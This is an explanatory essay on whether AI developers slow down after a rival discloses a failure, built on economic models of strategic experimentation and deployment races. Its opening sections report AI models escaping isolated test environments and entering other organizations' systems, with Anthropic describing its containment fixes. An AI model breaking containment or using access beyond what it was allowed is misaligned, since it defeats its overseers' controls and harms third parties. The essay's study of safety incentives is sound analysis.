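# Do AI developers slow down when a rival's failure becomes known?

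## What rivals can learn from a disclosed AI failure

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's computer systems. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for signs of the same thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search, which found three incidents that Anthropic had not known about.

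AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, decide when to train, test and release systems whose dangers they only partly understand. They also watch each other. When one discloses a failure, its competitors get evidence about their own systems that they did not have to produce themselves. They may become more cautious, carry on as before, or hurry, since a rival busy with repairs is easier to overtake. The question is which of these happens and under what conditions. Anthropic's search provides only a small part of the answer, because a company can go through its old records carefully and still release its next model on schedule.

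### Incidents, disclosures and deployment

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have caused serious harm. For example, it is an incident if a model enters a stranger's database during a test, even if it damages nothing. Official definitions are often narrower. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The broader definition is more useful for studying what rivals learn, because a near miss can teach them as much as an accident. Economists use *hazard* differently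 from the OECD, to mean either a possible source of harm in a system, such as a gap in the isolation of a test environment, or the chance that harm occurs.

A *disclosure* makes an incident or a dangerous finding known outside the developer, either to everyone or to a limited group. Rivals can learn only from the disclosures that reach them. Anthropic made both kinds in July, notifying its testing partner and the affected organizations on the 27th and the public on the 30th.

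*Deployment* makes a model available outside the developer, for example to paying customers. *Internal use* is use by the developer's own staff, for example when an unreleased model writes code for the company's researchers. A model can be dangerous before it is released. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models in the July incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so delaying releases could not have prevented its part in the incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Rivals see internal models late, if at all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of AI races, a firm is more tempted to race ahead of a rival that is holding back when internal capabilities take longer to become visible, because it can build a larger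 lead before the rival reacts.

*First-mover advantage*, the lasting gain in market share from deploying before a rival, encourages firms to deploy early. For example, a company whose AI agent has spent a year learning a customer's habits will often keep that customer when a competing agent arrives. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace the advantage to such switching costs, to the user data that improves an early entrant's model, and to the help that a developer's own models give its researchers. *Information spillover*, which is what one firm learns at no cost from another firm's experience, encourages firms to wait. If a rival's product reaches the market first and misbehaves, everyone finds out. A firm that deliberately waits to learn this way is *free-riding*. It might, for instance, hold back its own shopping agent for six months to see whether the rival's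 agent loses customers' money.

### From a rival's failure to one's own risk

How much a developer should learn from a rival's failure depends on *correlated risk*, the degree to which a flaw in one firm's system makes the same flaw more likely in another's. For example, two developers that rent test environments from the same contractor both inherit the contractor's mistakes.

Language models from different companies tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for pairs from the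 same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, though leaked answers in the training data may account for some of the agreement. Given evidence of this kind, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats having different developers as a weak sign that two models will fail independently.

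Wrong answers on a quiz are quite different from a security breach, and a faulty test environment is more a flaw in a company's procedures than in its model. In the July case, whether OpenAI and Anthropic had the same problem depends on how it is described. Both companies' models reached the internet from a closed test, but the mechanisms differed. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability, while Anthropic reports that its models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. The disclosure mainly gave Anthropic an idea of where to look.

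Rivals can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to learn from the news. The rule takes all the cases that fit the news and gives the share in which the claim is true. Suppose that each of two developers has a 20% chance of having an unsafe system, and that the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, where 0 means the risks are independent and 1 means the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then sort 100 such pairs of developers as follows.

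| | Rival's system unsafe | Rival's system safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Own system unsafe** | 12 | 8 |
| **Own system safe** | 8 | 72 |

Before any news about the rival, the developer's own system is unsafe in 20 of 100 cases. This 20% risk is the *prior*. If the rival deploys and fails, only the 20 cases in the left-hand column remain possible. The developer's own system is unsafe in 12 of them, so the risk rises to 60%. If the rival deploys safely, the right-hand column applies and the risk falls to 10% (8 of 80 cases). The revised risk in either case is the *posterior belief*. The rival's failure would leave the risk at 20% if the correlation were 0 and raise it to 100% if the correlation were 1.

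The two posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, average to the prior (a fifth of 60% plus four fifths of 10% is 20%), so a rival's failure can raise a developer's estimate of its own risk only if a rival's success would lower it. Hearing nothing from a rival lowers the estimate less than hearing of a success, because the rival may have hidden a failure.

Testing changes the estimate again. Suppose the developer runs a test that catches nine unsafe systems in ten and never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. The test would miss about 1.2 of the 12 unsafe cases and pass all 8 safe ones, so the risk is now 13%. A developer that tested only because of the disclosure is therefore justifiably less worried than it was before its rival failed. A developer that would have run the same test anyway is more worried than it would have been without the rival's failure, when a clean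 result would have lowered its estimate to about 2%.

### Three kinds of news

Rivals can learn about a hazard from a disclosed AI failure, which gives them a reason to be cautious. They can also learn about the company that disclosed the failure.

A disclosure can show rivals that a developer is ahead or that it has been delayed, and they may take either as a reason to hurry. A developer that warns of a model able to find serious holes in widely used software also reveals that it has such a model, and rivals may speed up so as not to fall behind. If the disclosure reveals a delay, they may try to gain ground while they can. After the July incident, OpenAI put strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced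 the company to pause its own model training. Later details may change what rivals conclude. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the intrusion, which gave competitors less reason to expect a gap in its product line.

Rivals may also learn of a remedy. If the developer that disclosed the failure explains what it changed and reports that the change works, others can copy it and resume work they had stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the measures under which the company restarted the tests it had halted in July, in enough detail for another developer to adopt several of them. A rival that had stopped similar tests could take the list, perhaps correctly, as grounds for resuming.

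Reasoning alone cannot settle the combined effect of these kinds of news, because the same change in belief about risk can lead a developer to wait or to go ahead, depending on the payoffs. Suppose a safe release earns a developer $1 billion, an unsafe one costs it $1 billion, and a rival's failure raises its estimate of the risk from 20% to 60%. Releasing was worth $0.6 billion on average and now loses $0.2 billion, so the developer should wait. But if the law makes the developer pay only half the cost of an unsafe release, it still gains $0.1 billion on average and carries on. If it must pay the full cost but the rival's withdrawal doubles the profit from a safe release, it gains $0.2 billion on average by going ahead.

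News of a rival's progress may not make others hurry. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a competitor that fully believes a warning but may still speed up if it thinks the discloser is likely enough to be ahead. This result depends on the competitor having some hope of closing the lead, and if the lead looks unassailable, the same news discourages pursuit. Drug companies face a similar problem. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studies how they decide whether to continue a project after a competitor's project fails, when the failure both teaches them something about the science and changes the competition they will face. The direction and size of these effects are empirical questions, and the answers may differ from one disclosure to the next.

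### Four responses and the evidence for each

"Becoming more cautious" can mean several things that cost very different amounts.

*Checking* means searching one's own systems and records for the disclosed problem. Good evidence of checking is a dated account of what the developer searched and why it began. Anthropic's review meets that standard. It covered 141,006 test runs and started on July 23, and Anthropic stated what prompted it.

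*Fixing* a problem means changing the system so that the problem cannot recur, or does less damage if it does. A promise to improve is weak evidence of a fix. A description of what changed is stronger, and a failed attempt by outsiders to defeat the change is stronger still. One of the fixes Anthropic describes is a classifier, an automatic filter, that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test before they take effect.

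A developer may also *pause some work*, such as one class of tests or one training run, while the rest goes on. The evidence is the scope of the pause and the dates it began and ended, but the trigger also matters. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 after its staff found suspicious ones. A developer that found nothing suspicious in its records might not have paused any work.

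*Delaying a release* means deploying a model later than the developer had planned. It is the hardest of the four responses to document because it requires knowing the plan. A model released in October is late only if the company meant to release it earlier. Ding makes the same point about acceleration. To classify a competitor's move as acceleration, one must compare its date with the computing or deployment schedule that existed before the warning, and exclude moves that only give defenders wider access to a model. Developers rarely publish such schedules. A company can also check, fix and pause for weeks while its next model is still in training, so evidence of any of those three does not establish a delay.

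The word *pacing*, common in the debate since the summer of 2026, further obscures these differences. It means deliberately keeping AI development slow enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety above speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs processes that guard against a race to the bottom. In such a race, all firms deploy early even though they would all profit more if they all waited. A disclosure could lead to a good deal of pacing within companies but none across the field.

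### The missing comparison

The effect of a rival's disclosure on a developer is the difference between what the developer did afterwards and what it would have done without the disclosure. Nobody observes the latter, so even a perfect record of the safety measures a developer took in August 2026 would not measure the effect of a disclosure made in July.

Anthropic's own history shows how the list could mislead. In April 2026, three months before OpenAI's disclosure, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and began an effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If it had taken those steps in August, an observer would very likely have attributed them to the events of July. Disclosures and precautions also share a cause. As models grow more capable, they produce more incidents and give every developer more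 reason for care, so disclosures and precautions would rise together even if no company read another's announcements.

Krieger supplies the comparison with a method economists call difference-in-differences, which measures how behavior changes in a group affected by a piece of news and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The method suits drug development because researchers can follow individual projects. It suits AI poorly because there are only a handful of leading developers and they all read the same announcement on the same day, which leaves no unaffected group. Ding therefore concludes that public records cannot establish whether a warning by Anthropic in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

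An experiment avoids this difficulty by randomly choosing who hears the news, but its participants do not run AI companies. For the companies, the closest substitutes are plans dated before the disclosure and developers' stated reasons for what they did. Anthropic's statement that it began its search because of OpenAI is fairly good evidence of the second kind, since the search started within two days and looked for the behavior OpenAI had described. A company that says it postponed a model for safety deserves more doubt, because saying so gains it a reputation for care and outsiders cannot see the original release date.

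## Models of firms that learn from one another's trials

Economic models can provide a comparison that the public record lacks, because an economist can add a rival to a model, or hide the rival's results, without changing anything else. The most relevant models come from the study of *strategic experimentation*, which covers firms that learn from both their own trials and each other's.

In these models, each firm divides its effort between a safe option, whose value it knows, and a risky one, whose value it can discover only through trials. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with two levers. For an AI developer, the safe option might be to keep selling last year's model and the risky one to deploy a new agent. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem from one decision-maker to several who watch each other. Because firms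 can learn from each other's trials, each is tempted to free-ride by leaving the trials to its rivals. But a firm that expects its rivals to try the risky option later also has a reason to try more now, because encouraging results will lead them to try it sooner, and the firm will learn from their trials too. In their model, this *encouragement effect* is weaker than free-riding.

### Why each firm tries too little

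Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, use a simpler version in which the decisive news arrives all at once. In one of their examples, a group of oil companies can drill at a new site that is either rich or barren. The first find proves to everyone that the site is rich. Until then, each month without a find makes all the companies less hopeful, and if none comes, they eventually give up.

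Suppose that an established site earns a company $1 million a year. The new site, if rich, yields a find worth $4 million about once a year, and otherwise yields nothing. The companies discount the future so heavily that an extra $1 million a year forever is worth only $1 million today. When the chance that the site is rich has fallen to 12%, drilling there earns an average of $480,000 a year, which is $520,000 less than the old site. Drilling also brings about a 12% chance per year of a find that would permanently raise every company's income by $3 million a year. That chance is worth $360,000 a year to each company. This is less than the $520,000 given up, so a company that decides for itself stops drilling, although two companies that pooled their profits would continue because the chance is worth $720,000 to them together.

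With these numbers, companies that pooled their profits would keep exploring until the chance fell to 10%, while companies acting separately stop at about 14%, as a company with no rivals would. Keller and colleagues show that in the symmetric equilibrium, where all companies follow the same plan and none can gain by changing its own plan alone, this stopping point does not depend on the number of companies. If the site is barren, ten companies explore no more in total than one would.

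The encouragement effect is missing here because a company can persuade its rivals to drill again only by striking oil, and after that it has nothing left to learn from them.

### Bad news

The theory changes when the news that firms await is bad, as news of an AI incident is. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which aircraft makers adopted because they were lighter than nickel-cadmium ones. After several incidents in which the new batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

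In the main version of their model, the technology is either safe for all the firms or unsafe for all of them, so the correlation between their risks, in the terms used earlier, is 1. A safe technology never breaks down, while an unsafe one causes costly breakdowns at random moments but at a known average rate. The firms see each other's choices and breakdowns, and each pays for its own breakdowns. A single breakdown at any firm proves that the technology is unsafe, and all the firms then abandon it for good and return to the safe option.

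Confidence that a technology is safe grows as long as it doesn't break down, and Bayes' rule determines how fast. Suppose the technology has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe one causes an average of one breakdown a year at each firm that deploys it. If breakdowns occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt), which is 37% for one firm over one year. Of 1,000 such technologies, 300 would be unsafe, and about 110 of those would get through the first year without a breakdown, as would all 700 safe ones. After a year without a breakdown, the chance that the technology is unsafe is therefore 110 in 810, or 13.6%.

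If two firms deploy, an unsafe technology must stay quiet at both of them, and only about 41 of the 300 would do so. The chance falls to 5.5%. In general, when N firms have deployed for t years without a breakdown, a prior p becomes

p′ = p·e^(−Nλt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−Nλt)).

A firm learns exactly as much from a rival's quiet year as from its own. Free-riding is attractive because a firm that stays out of the market and watches one rival for a year also reaches 13.6%, without risking anything.

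With one firm deployed, the formula gives an 81% chance that the year passes without a failure and the estimate falls from 30% to 13.6%, and a 19% chance that a failure raises it to 100%. Firms in this model stop when a failure is disclosed, but most of the time they hear of none and speed up, provided they believe they would have heard of any.

### What a second firm changes

Keller and Rady illustrate their results with numbers that fit the same example if read as millions of dollars. Holding back costs a firm $2 million a year in lost earnings, each breakdown costs $8 million, and discounting is as heavy as in the oil example. A firm that looked only at the present would deploy if the chance that the technology was unsafe was below 25%, since a quarter of $8 million is $2 million.

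A lone firm that looks ahead accepts more risk, because it can stop after the first breakdown. If the technology is unsafe, that breakdown costs it $8 million, and holding back from then on costs another $2 million, valued at that date. The breakdown comes after a year on average, and discounting halves the total to $5 million. Deploying a safe technology costs nothing, so the expected cost of deploying is $5 million times the chance that the technology is unsafe. Never deploying costs $2 million, so the lone firm deploys at any risk up to 40%. Two firms that share their costs learn twice as fast and deploy at any risk up to 50%.

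Two firms that decide separately behave in a more complicated way. The table uses Keller and Rady's formulas for the symmetric equilibrium, in which a firm may commit only part of its capacity to the risky option, for example by releasing an agent to some of its customers.

| Chance that the technology is unsafe | One firm alone | Two firms deciding separately | Two firms sharing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
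| 30% | deploys fully | both deploy fully | both deploy fully |
| 36% | deploys fully | 63% of capacity each | both deploy fully |
| 39% | deploys fully | 36% of capacity each | both deploy fully |
| 42% | holds back | 17% of capacity each | both deploy fully |
| 48% | holds back | both hold back | both deploy fully |

Free-riding is most visible at 39%, where the two firms together deploy less than one firm would without a rival. The encouragement effect appears at 42%. A lone firm would hold back, but each of the two runs a small trial, because a quiet month would lead the other to deploy more widely and both would learn from that. The oil example lacked this effect because a success there left nothing to learn. A quiet month is also good news, but it isn't conclusive, so a rival's later trials remain useful.

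Keller and Rady conclude that aircraft makers who could learn from each other would start using the new batteries sooner, even if none of them gained by being first. A firm could therefore deploy a technology that it would have held back if alone, even without competitive pressure.

Waiting for a rival to go first does not always help a firm, either. Besides the symmetric equilibrium, there are others in which the firms take turns. In one, the first firm deploys alone while the risk still looks high, and after enough time without a failure, the second takes over and the first stops. The second firm avoids the most dangerous period but still ends up worse off, because all it gets from the first firm's trial is its own turn at deploying alone.

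### When firms hide their trials or their results

Rivals see little of how a developer uses its AI internally. In the model in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016), firms see each other's breakdowns but not whether the others are trying the risky option. The paper compares this to tax evasion, where the decision to evade is private but getting caught is usually public.

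Silence may now mean either that the technology is safe or that rivals have not started using it. A firm that has itself deployed for several months leans towards thinking the technology is safe, while a firm that has been waiting gives more weight to the possibility that its rivals are waiting too. The two firms come to disagree about the risk, although they began with the same estimate and have heard the same public news.

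The firms also cannot settle on fixed starting dates, because each does best to wait and learn if its rival is about to start, but to start now if its rival will start late. In equilibrium each firm therefore picks its date at random and, once it has started, continues until something breaks down. With the numbers above and a 36% chance that the technology is unsafe, each firm has a 19% chance of starting at once and a 59% chance of waiting until the latest date worth considering, just under six months away. Otherwise it starts somewhere in between. If the chance that the technology is unsafe is 42%, neither firm ever starts. A firm that went first could not show its rival that the absence of breakdowns meant anything, so the encouragement effect disappears.

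Bonatti and Hörner show that the firms' costs are lower when they can see each other's trials. A visible trial that goes well makes rivals more optimistic, so they try more, which partly offsets free-riding. If trials are hidden, adding firms to the market does not make any of them better off. But when the firms are waiting for good news, as in the oil example, a visible trial without a success discourages the others, and firms do better when they cannot see each other's trials.

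For AI, this suggests that a record without incidents is informative only if rivals know how much the system was used. Rivals would learn more from a developer that reported both incidents and how widely its staff had used an unreleased model than from one that reported only incidents. However, firms in the theoretical model use what they learn to deploy sooner.

The opposite arrangement, in which firms see each other's trials but not the results, can lead to too much experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two firms that take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that costs money to try. If the risky option is good, each trial has a fixed chance of success, and if it is bad, no trial ever succeeds. A firm therefore knows the option is good after one success, but its rival sees only that it made the trial.

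A firm that keeps trying therefore looks like a firm that has succeeded. After repeated failures, a firm can keep trying so that its rival stays hopeful and runs more trials, one of which may succeed. The rival allows for this deception, but the firms still make at least as many trials as they would if results were public. Some number of trials would maximize the firms' joint profits. When the risky option is bad, the firms make at most twice that number and at least two fewer than it. When results are public, they never exceed it.

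These bounds hold only if the firms do not randomize and each takes a rival's return to the safe option as a sign that the rival's trials have failed. For some values of the costs and probabilities, no equilibrium of this kind exists. The revised version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (2026), has the same limits.

The hidden results in this model are commercial successes, so it applies most directly to a developer whose competitors see it spending on a product line and infer that the line is profitable. It does not cover hidden breakdowns. Rivals might similarly infer that a product is safe because its developer keeps it on the market, since they cannot tell a developer with an undisclosed incident from one that has had none. It is unclear whether this would also lead to excessive deployment, because a breakdown does harm beyond the disappointment of a failed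 trial for oil.

### How far the assumptions fit AI

The most important assumption is that each firm pays for its own breakdowns. When an AI system causes harm, much of the cost may fall on other people. Suppose the lone firm in the example pays only half the cost of a breakdown, or $4 million. It will then deploy at any risk up to 67%, compared with 40% if it paid the full cost. If it pays less than a quarter, even an unsafe technology costs it less than the $2 million a year it would lose by holding back. Such a firm keeps deploying after a rival's breakdown is disclosed, even though it then knows for certain that its own system is unsafe.

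In these papers, firms try too little when they try less than would be best for the firms together. If customers or bystanders bear the harm, the amount of deployment that free-riding produces may already be too much for society, and arrangements that encourage further trials, such as letting firms observe each other, could make matters worse. Bonatti and Hörner say that their framework also fits technologies that are undesirable for society because they harm others, but their welfare results count only the firms' own costs.

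AI systems also change from year to year, so a year without a breakdown is weaker evidence about the next model, which may have abilities that the old one lacked. Suppose that the estimated chance that a system is unsafe has fallen to 13.6% after such a year, and the developer then releases a new version with a 10% chance of making a safe system unsafe. The estimate rises to 22%, which reverses about half of the earlier fall. However, developers can repair a system after a breakdown, whereas Keller and Rady's firms can only abandon it, so a pause after an AI incident may be much shorter than their model implies.

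Free-riding may matter less when the technology keeps improving. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models firms whose exploration keeps producing new public knowledge that later innovations build on. Knowledge from rivals arrives sooner and makes further exploration more worthwhile, and this feedback can greatly reduce free-riding. Developers in this setting have a reason to keep exploring besides beating each other to market.

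Incidents are seldom conclusive, either. Keller and Rady also study the case in which even a safe technology occasionally breaks down. If an unsafe system averages one incident a year and a safe one averages one every five years, each incident makes the odds that the system is unsafe five times as high. A firm that initially saw a 5% chance that the system was unsafe would raise its estimate to 21% after one incident and to 57% after another soon afterwards. It could reasonably keep deploying after the first and stop after the second. A developer that carries on after a rival discloses one incident has therefore not necessarily ignored it.

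Weak evidence can even leave the firms worse off. In the numerical example, firms commit only part of their capacity when the risk is between 33% and about 46%. Keller and Rady show that firms in this range would turn down a free but only slightly informative signal about the technology, because the resulting change in their rivals' trials would hurt them more than the information would help. A vague disclosure might similarly hurt developers that are already hesitating, though a thorough one would still help them.

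The calculation also assumes that every breakdown becomes public. If a rival disclosed only half of its breakdowns and kept deploying after the undisclosed ones, a year without a disclosed breakdown would lower the estimate from 30% to 21%, compared with 13.6% under full disclosure.

Finally, the firms in these models do not compete for customers. A rival's deployment affects a firm only through the information it reveals, so a firm loses no more by waiting when others have already deployed. It would lose more if there were a first-mover advantage.

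## A model of when competing AI firms deploy

Keller and Rady's model leaves out competition for customers, which Choi and colleagues add. In the model with competition, two firms learn from each other's failures, but a firm that waits for news may lose most of the customers to its rival.

The firms are identical, and each has an AI system ready to release. Each firm can deploy in the first of two periods, or it can spend that period testing its system and then decide whether to deploy in the second. A safe system earns money in every period it is on the market. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period the firm deploys it, everyone learns of the catastrophe, and the firm withdraws the system for good. The firms' choices depend on six parameters.

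| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | chance that a firm's system is unsafe, before any news | 0.3 |
| L | liability, or what an unsafe system costs the firm, relative to what a safe one earns in a period | 3 |
| β | chance that a test exposes an unsafe system | 0.5 |
| ρ | correlation between the two firms' risks | 0.1 or 0.8 |
| k | market share that a firm keeps in the second period if it alone deployed in the first | 0.6 to 0.9 |
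| δ | weight of second-period profits relative to first-period ones | 1 |

In Keller and Rady's formula, λ was a rate of breakdowns, but here it is a probability. Suppose that a safe system earns $1 billion a period when it is the only one on the market. An unsafe one then costs its developer $3 billion. When both firms are on the market, they split the customers, and each firm's profit or liability shrinks with its share. Tests raise no false alarms, and each firm keeps its test results private.

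### The follower's decision

Suppose that one firm has deployed and the other, the follower, has waited. If its test has exposed a flaw, the follower stays out of the market whatever happened to its rival. If the test found nothing, the follower still has to allow for a flaw that the test missed. When the chance of that is p, deploying earns 1 − p on average and costs pL, so the follower deploys only if

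p < 1/(1 + L).

With a liability of $3 billion, the limit is 25%. The follower works out p in two steps. First, the rival's result changes the chance that the follower's own system is unsafe from λ to a new value, q. If the rival's system proved safe, q is λ(1 − ρ), and if it failed, q is λ + ρ(1 − λ). With no news of the rival, q is simply λ. The follower's clean test then lowers q to

p = q(1 − β) / (1 − qβ).

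| What the follower knows | Weak correlation (ρ = 0.1) | Strong correlation (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test, no news of the rival | 17.6%, deploys | 17.6%, deploys |
| Clean test, rival's system safe | 15.6%, deploys | 3.1%, deploys |
| Clean test, rival's system failed | 22.7%, deploys | 75.4%, stays out |

Of 1,000 pairs of firms with strongly correlated risks, the rival's system is unsafe in 300, and in 258 of those the follower's is unsafe too. A test that catches half of the unsafe systems misses 129 and passes all 42 safe ones. So 129 of the 171 followers with a clean test and a failed rival, or 75.4%, are about to release an unsafe system. With weak correlation, only 111 of the 300 followers have an unsafe system. The test misses about 56 of those and passes the 189 safe ones, so about 56 of the 245 followers with a clean test are about to release an unsafe system.

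A failure therefore stops the follower only if the follower thinks its own system may well share the flaw and does not trust its tests to find it. In the example, the follower carries on whenever ρ is below 0.14. With ρ at 0.8, it would carry on if its tests caught at least about 95% of unsafe systems.

A developer that wants to go ahead after a rival's failure can therefore argue that its system is built differently, or that it has tested for the problem. Either claim may be true, but the developer is relying on its own estimates of ρ and β, and it has a commercial reason to choose estimates that favor deployment. If it believes its tests catch 95% of unsafe systems when they catch only half, it will deploy a system that has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

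The rival's withdrawal also leaves the follower with the whole market. This doesn't affect the follower's decision in the model, because liability grows with market share just as profit does. In practice, a catastrophe could cost a small supplier as much as a large one, and a rival's failure could then lead the follower to deploy when a success would have kept it out. Suppose that an unsafe system would cost the follower $3 billion however few customers it had, that ρ is 0.1, and that a successful rival would keep 60% of the market. After the rival's success, the follower could earn at most $400 million and would accept a risk of up to 12%. It faces a risk of 16%, so it would stay out. After the rival's failure, it could earn $1 billion and would accept a risk of up to 25%. It faces 23%, so it would deploy.

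Choi and colleagues also assume that every failure becomes public automatically. If the rival could hide a failure and stay on the market, a follower that mistook silence for success would estimate its own risk at 3% when ρ is 0.8. If it knew about the failure, it would estimate the risk at 75%.

The model covers only the decision to release, so it is of little use for studying smaller responses to a disclosure. The follower in the model tests its system whether or not the rival fails, and cannot repair a flaw. The model therefore has no equivalent of Anthropic's search of its records in July 2026.

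### Deploying before anyone knows

There is a follower only if one of the firms waits, and neither has to wait. Choi and colleagues concentrate on risks above the limit of 1/(1 + L) to see when a firm would wait. Above that limit, a firm that considered only the first period would not deploy. Below it, both firms deploy at once, which also maximizes their joint profit. In the example, the risk is 30% and the limit is 25%. A firm that deploys alone has a 70% chance of earning $1 billion and a 30% chance of losing $3 billion, so it expects to lose $200 million in the first period.

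The simplest case is the one in which tests are perfect (β = 1). A firm that waits then learns everything about its system at no risk, and two firms that coordinated would both wait. A firm acting for itself may still deploy early to win customers. Its expected gain from a head start is

δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (k − ½).

Without a head start, the firm would have half the market. The head start matters only if the rival's system is also safe, because otherwise the rival drops out. When ρ is 0.8, both systems are safe in 65.8% of cases.

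A firm's expected gain from deploying early depends on what it thinks its rival will do. The *preemption incentive* is the gain if the rival waits, and the *fear of missing out* is the gain if the rival also deploys early. With perfect tests, the fear of missing out is stronger because firms that deploy together share the market and therefore the first-period loss. Each expects to lose $100 million, instead of the $200 million it would expect to lose by deploying alone.

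The table gives each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars, when tests are perfect, δ is 1 and ρ is 0.8.

| Share kept by a lone early entrant | Both deploy early | Deploys early while rival waits | Waits while rival deploys early | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 271 | 434 | 108 | 371 | both deploy early |
| 80% | 271 | 368 | 174 | 371 | both deploy early, or both wait |
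| 60% | 271 | 237 | 305 | 371 | both wait |

When a lone early entrant keeps 90% of the market, each firm does better to deploy early whatever the other does. In this race to the bottom, both deploy early, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had waited.

At 80%, each firm prefers to do what the other does. Deploying early would bring in $3 million less than waiting if the rival waits, but waiting would cost $97 million if the rival deploys early. Both firms would prefer that they both wait, but each will wait only if it trusts the other to, and a credible rumor of a launch could lead both to deploy early. At 60%, a head start is worth too little to justify the first-period loss, so both firms wait even if one suspects the other of preparing to deploy.

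Firms are more likely to race when the safety of their systems is correlated. If a rival's system is likely to be safe when a firm's own is, a firm that waits will probably face an established competitor. With the early entrant's share at 80%, raising the correlation ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 removes the equilibrium in which both firms wait. Greater similarity between systems therefore makes a rival's failure more informative to a firm that has waited, but it also makes firms less likely to wait. Once both have deployed, each learns about its own system directly, and the other's failure comes too late to affect its decision to deploy.

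### When tests miss flaws

If tests are imperfect, deployment reveals problems that testing misses, so each firm would like the other to deploy first. The incentive to wait is strongest when ρ is 1, because one firm's deployment then shows whether both systems are safe. Suppose that tests catch 75% of unsafe systems and that a lone early entrant keeps 60% of the market, while liability and δ stay as before. The outcome then depends on the risk as follows.

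| Chance that the systems are unsafe | What the firms do in the first period | What would maximize their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 29% | both deploy | one or both deploying |
| 29% to 32% | one deploys and the other waits | one or both deploying |
| 32% to 37% | neither deploys | one or both deploying |
| 37% to 43% | neither deploys | neither deploying |

At a risk of 35%, a firm that deployed alone would expect to lose $10 million over the two periods, while its rival would expect to earn $260 million. The first firm would bear the whole cost of the trial and then share the market with a rival that learned from it without paying. Neither firm is therefore willing to go first. Both rely on their tests instead and expect $95 million each, although they could expect $125 million each by deploying together.

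When tests are accurate and customers are loyal, firms have the opposite problem and deploy too early. If tests catch 95% of unsafe systems and the early entrant keeps 90% of the market, then at a risk of 30% both firms deploy immediately and expect $250 million each. They would expect $306 million each if both waited, because they would learn nearly as much from the tests as from deployment.

For correlations below 1, Choi and colleagues set L and δ to 1, which puts the limit for deployment at 50%, and examine risks above that limit. If a lone early entrant keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur at risks up to about 62%. As the risk grows, the expected loss overtakes the value of a head start, and the firms stop racing. Between 62% and 73%, they may deploy too little in the first period, because a trial is worthwhile for the two firms together but not for either one alone.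 Above 73% there is no distortion, because neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated.

These boundaries show where a distortion occurs for some combination of test accuracy and correlation, so a pair of firms in the first band does not necessarily race. They also depend on the assumption that, when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the more profitable one. Without that assumption, a race driven by the fear of missing out can also occur in the middle band, and even when the two firms' risks are independent.

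Whether a firm would heed its rival's failure also affects whether it waits to deploy. Some firms trust their own tests enough to deploy after a clean result, regardless of what happened to the rival. Such a firm learns nothing useful by letting the rival go first, and Choi and colleagues show that it becomes more eager to deploy early when it expects its rival to do so. The developers that a disclosure would influence least are therefore the most prone to racing.

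A firm may also wait because it hopes that its rival will fail. Suppose that the firms' risks are independent, so a rival's failure doesn't change the follower's estimate of its own risk, and that there is little first-mover advantage. At risks above 50%, the early entrant will more likely than not have to withdraw, leaving the whole market to the firm that waited.

The model has only two firms, while several companies compete at the front of AI development. Adding a third firm would strengthen the case for waiting, because it could be another source of information, but would also weaken it by adding another competitor for customers. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The firms in the model are also alike, whereas real developers differ in how much weight they give to safety.

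### Learning by deploying and the option to withdraw

What is best for the firms need not be best for society, because society also includes the customers who benefit and the people who bear harm that firms do not pay for. Choi and colleagues find that no firm should deploy in the first period if that harm is large enough and the two periods count equally. How much a society gains by waiting depends on how it learns about the danger.

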